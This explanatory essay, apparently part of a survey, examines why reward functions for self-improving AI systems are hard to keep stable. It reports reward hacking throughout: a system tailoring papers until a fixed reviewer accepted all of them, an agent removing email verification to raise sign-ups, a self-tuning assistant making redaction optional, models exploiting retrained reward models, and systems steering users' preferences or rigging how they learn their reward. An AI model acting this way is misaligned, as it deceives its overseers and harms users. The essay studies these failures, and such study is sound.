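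A smaller experiment shows that the replacements prevent the system from tailoring its papers to one reviewer. With a fixed reviewer, the system learned to do this so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 papers, although that reviewer agreed with only 78 per cent of the human decisions in the labelled set. With replacements, the final reviewer agreed with over 90 per cent, but it had few tests, so the margin of error is wide.

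### When the labels are incomplete

A fixed set of labels plays roughly the same role in the Red Queen Gödel Machine as the original utility function does in the realistic agent. It keeps the standard from drifting, but it also keeps the standard's omissions in place. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased labels let evaluators drift, and that even good labels limit evaluators to the distinctions the labels make.

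Incomplete labels can cause a system to replace a better evaluator with a worse one. Suppose that ten of 100 patches contain a security flaw but are labelled acceptable because they pass every test. Evaluator A ignores security and agrees with 80 labels, including those ten. Evaluator B judges the other 90 patches equally well but rejects the ten flawed ones, so it agrees with only 70 labels. If B is the current evaluator, the replacement rule will replace it with A. The bound on losses still holds because it applies only to agreement with the labels.

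Outside measurements can have the same gap. The simulator in Park and Choi's experiment counted only sign-ups, so it rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The language-model judge, though usually less reliable than the simulator, rejected that change on the grounds that it would just add unverified accounts.

Labelled examples may also fail to represent the work the system later produces. On DeepSWE, the code reviewer was replaced three times before the best programming agent appeared, and its score on the labelled examples rose each time. Yet every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the failing patches it reviewed during the search. Their verdicts can have given the search little information about which patches worked, so they probably don't explain much of the system's lead. Changes to code that the programmer and reviewer shared may have helped more.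 The researchers found that these made up 83 per cent of the accepted code changes. The final reviewer accepted only 21 per cent of failing patches, but it also rejected 65 per cent of passing ones.

To train evaluators on more than the labels, the system can keep a pool of work that a replaced evaluator accepted and reward new evaluators for rejecting it. The researchers used this to correct a bias in paper review, where the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of each, but agreement with the human decisions fell from 84 to 80 per cent.

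Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good, but no person graded the AI-written ones. The pool also counts every paper as a reject, including any that deserved acceptance. A pool like this can make an evaluator stricter, but it can't show which papers are good.

The system's operators can add that judgement by extending the labels. The design allows the standard to change between epochs, so they could relabel the ten unsafe patches and let B compete again. But they would have to discover the security flaws some other way, because evaluator A's scores would not indicate a problem.

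## Why a stable reward function is hard to design

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators but keeps the labels it tests them against, so whether its reward is stable depends on the meaning of "stable". The word can refer to four different properties:

- The reward still ranks behaviour correctly when the system searches hard for high scores.
- It stays valid as the system's abilities and data change.
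- The system does not rewrite it.
- The people it serves still endorse it.

A reward can have one of these properties and lack another. The boat-racing agent never rewrote its game's score, but the score failed under strong optimisation. A reward for leaving no visible dirt is safe for a cleaning robot that can only vacuum, however hard it optimises, but not after an upgrade gives the robot an arm that can push dirt under the rug. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An assistant that refuses is following its original reward perfectly, but Alice may no longer endorse that reward.

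The argument that a reward is unlikely to keep all four properties under self-tuning has five premises, which are different kinds of claim.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An evaluation covers only part of what matters | Depends on the domain |
| Optimisation moves effort towards what the evaluation covers | A theorem in simplified models, but the size of the effect is empirical |
| Self-tuning can invalidate an earlier check | Possible in theory, but how often it happens is empirical |
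| A system can change what people want | Depends on the domain, with a theorem about when this raises the reward |
| A fixed reward keeps its errors, while a revisable one can drift or give the system a way to steer it | The first half is true by definition, and theorems cover the steering |

### An evaluation covers only part of what matters

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe the quality of a system's work in terms of at least two aspects, such as speed, accuracy and security. They assume that the evaluation responds to only some of these aspects, that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the system has limited effort to spend. From these assumptions they prove that the system will neglect the aspects that the evaluation leaves out.

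The theorem's assumptions are meant to be ones that no alignment researcher would deny. But the theorem doesn't prove that K is smaller than N, which is an assumption about the task.

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case where a reward can cover everything it is meant to assess. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, which is all that validity requires. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification can achieve this full coverage, but consider it unrealistic for general AI. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards a program can verify allow much longer optimisation than reward models trained on human preferences.

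The premise is therefore false for a system that searches for a proof of a fixed statement, if the checker has no bugs and the system's designers want only a valid proof. It is true if they also want a proof that people can learn from. It is also true if the system writes the formal statement itself, because it could prove something easier than what the designers meant. Software tests are usually much less complete than proof checkers, as the lookup-table compiler showed.

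### Optimisation moves effort towards what the evaluation covers

In the model of Wang and Huang, more effort on an aspect always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The designers give aspect i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ if it covers that aspect. The system then behaves as if the weights were

Covered: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

Not covered: (1 − λ)wᵢ

λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from the designers' objective, to the extent that the system has internalised it. Aspects of the task that the evaluation doesn't measure keep the smallest fraction of their true weight, so they get too little effort. The economists Holmström and Milgrom published the same result for human workers in 1991.

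Suppose a coding agent has 10 hours to divide between speed and security. The designers value both equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the ideal split is 5 hours each. However, the evaluation covers only speed, with a weight of 1.

| λ | Hours on speed | Hours on security | Loss in total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
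| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

The theorem guarantees some loss for every λ above zero, but the loss can be trivial. It is measured against the ideal split, so an agent can fall short of that and still improve on the designers' earlier results. If an earlier agent spent only one hour on each aspect, its total quality was 2, while even the agent at λ = 0.9 reaches about 3.5. The loss is also smaller if the same work improves both aspects, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

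It takes a different model to show that optimisation leaves people worse off than before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system that must trade some things people value against others because resources are limited. Its example is a content recommendation site whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The site's total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

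Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the system raises both equally at the expense of the other two. The total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, the other two are zero, and the total is 14.1, below the starting total.

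Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when such losses can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, any change must become impossible or undesirable if the system pushes it far enough, and something the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. Under those conditions, every fixed, incomplete proxy eventually causes severe harm, whatever optimisation method the system uses.

This theorem assumes that the system maximises the proxy fully. If it stops earlier, an approximate reward may be good enough, and the same paper gives conditions that guarantee improvement. The proxy must include whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources, the system must not waste resources, and the designers must update the proxy before the system has moved far. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right things to count until all four values reach 5, the point where the total is highest.

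The designers therefore need to know what matters most at each point, and the system has to change slowly compared with how often they review it. If self-tuning makes the system faster, it can start changing too quickly for that review schedule before the next review. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately.

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and tested it on a separate benchmark. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies to held-out prompts began with "Okay". In a similar experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". Stopping at the benchmark peak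 would have avoided the decline, but the reward model's score did not show when that was.

The strength of the effect elsewhere is hard to summarise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning. That comparison covers only one model family, and AIDE²'s hacking rate fell as it improved itself.

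### Self-tuning can invalidate an earlier check

As Skalse and colleagues showed, whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available, and self-tuning can add new ones. Wang and Huang make a related argument about tools. They assume that each new tool adds at least one aspect of quality and that a fixed share α of the pairs of tools adds another, since the output of one tool may be unsuitable as input for the other. With T tools,

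N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

At α = 0.2, 10 tools bring at least 19 aspects and 100 tools bring at least 1,090. If the designers can afford to check two aspects per tool, they can cover all 19 in the first case but only 200 of 1,090 (18 per cent) in the second. As the number of tools grows, the share covered approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

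A single judge could score the whole result with one number, though it may overlook some aspects. Wang and Huang argue that a judge that returns one number covers only one aspect, but this conflicts with their own model, in which the system already responds to a single weighted sum. If that sum included every aspect with the right weight, the system would divide its effort ideally.

They also conclude that reward hacking worsens without limit as tools are added, but their proof doesn't establish this. In their model, an evaluation that covers nothing causes no distortion, because every aspect's weight shrinks by the same factor. If the earlier example had 1,090 aspects, with λ = 0.5, an evaluation covering 200 of them would reduce total quality by about 5 per cent, and one covering 20 would reduce it by less than 1 per cent. This result depends on the system having internalised the designers'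 objective for its new tools as well, which is far from certain after self-tuning.

Experiments are needed to show how often old checks fail. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback with copies that couldn't. The self-tuning assistants completed 47.2 per cent of later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the copies. But they violated a safety requirement in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. One of them wrote a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional instead of the default.

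The researchers had searched for tasks that produced this contrast, so 44 per cent against zero greatly exaggerates the usual difference. Across all the candidate tasks, the self-tuning assistants failed in 32 per cent of attempts and the copies in 24 per cent. This comparison is fairer, although the researchers were still looking for failures when they collected those tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe when they trained on data they had generated, and that the damage built up from step to step.

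An evaluator's checks might stay valid if it improves along with the system. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that quickly learned to exploit a fixed reward model, until its videos collapsed. The paper proposes continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos, so that it learns about outputs that its original data didn't include.

Retraining a reward model on known exploits doesn't always prevent new ones. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the exploits they had found to the roughly 30,000 used to train their counselling reward model, then trained a new one. The language model hacked the new reward model too, mostly in new ways. Frequent small corrections worked better. Every five training steps, another model read a sample of replies and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the average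 benchmark score late in training was 3.84 instead of 3.39. The same model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which may have favoured the method.

Penalties of this kind can only address habits that have already appeared. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns that penalising the misbehaviour people notice can reward misbehaviour that is harder to notice. The evaluator and the system may also adapt to each other. Without outside information, both may settle on the same shortcuts, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). An improving evaluator is therefore a serious objection only if it keeps learning from something the system doesn't control.

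### A system can change what people want

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the person's state of mind, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward for the same step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so it can differ before and after the person changes.

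In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Doing nothing is worth zero to him at first. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing. By his original preferences, the same three steps are worth −300.

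Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to test eight possible objectives.

| Objective | What it maximises | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings by the person's preferences at each step | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final reward | Ratings of every step by the person's final preferences | Ignores Bob's original objection, so converting him pays even over one step |
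| Initial reward | Ratings of every step by the person's first preferences | Can lock those preferences in, or push the poet into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts | Ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still mislead the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, with no change allowed to how preferences would have developed | Often permits little except doing nothing |
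| Myopic reward | The rating of the current step only | Can choose clickbait that costs the user's trust later, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which preferences those are, and the system may still lead people away from them |
| Unambiguous improvement | Results that no possible version of the person rates below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

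These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also show that a longer horizon can give a system an incentive to influence the person. Their theorem covers a deterministic world in which the person can change once and can't change back. A system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change if the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

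Some influence is welcome, as in teaching or therapy. The mathematics isn't always enough to identify it, because the same numbers as in Bob's case could describe influence that seems desirable, such as getting someone who hates exercise to take it up and enjoy it. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

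*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI assistant, suggests that user ratings can reward unwanted influence. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when the assistant risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. When their values or actions seemed to have been affected, ratings were well below average, often with signs of regret. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Later feedback may therefore reveal only some of the harm. The study doesn't show that training on such ratings made an assistant more manipulative.

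This premise matters most for systems that deal with people, such as chatbots and recommenders. A system that tunes graphics kernels can do little to change what its designers want.

### Fixed and revisable rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. A designer can try to write a more complete reward now or leave some decisions until more information is available. A fixed reward keeps its original errors, and an agent that protects its reward will resist correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support updating the reward regularly, but only if the system doesn't interfere.

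*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while acting on it. It calls the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn. In the paper's example, a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends, and success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward by choosing which parent to ask.

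Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point from asking the father. It accepts a loss by both standards in order to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its possible rewards would lead the agent to accept a result that is certain to be worse under all of them.

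An agent may also avoid learning which reward is correct. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asked, it treated banker and doctor as equally likely to be the right career. It therefore went straight for the banker's money without asking, expecting a reward of 4.9. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

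These results apply to agents that take future revisions into account when they act. An agent trained only on immediate rewards has less reason to steer a later revision, though selection between agents can restore that incentive. Even when a reward-learning process is riggable, a particular system may not find a way to exploit it.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what people would have chosen if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can try to discover that choice but can't change it. However, the designers must specify in advance how the agent should work out what people would have chosen. A process that people can modify while the agent is running will, in the researchers' words, "almost certainly be riggable". Such a process lets designers correct mistakes, but it also gives the agent something to influence.

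Rewards can also go out of date when people's preferences change without any steering by the system. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that handles changing preferences by giving old data exponentially less weight, which limits regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices available. The method makes sense when people change their minds for their own reasons. But if the system changed their minds, giving more weight to recent data makes the reward adopt the new preferences sooner. For example, if the system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, asking him again what he wants will only confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.
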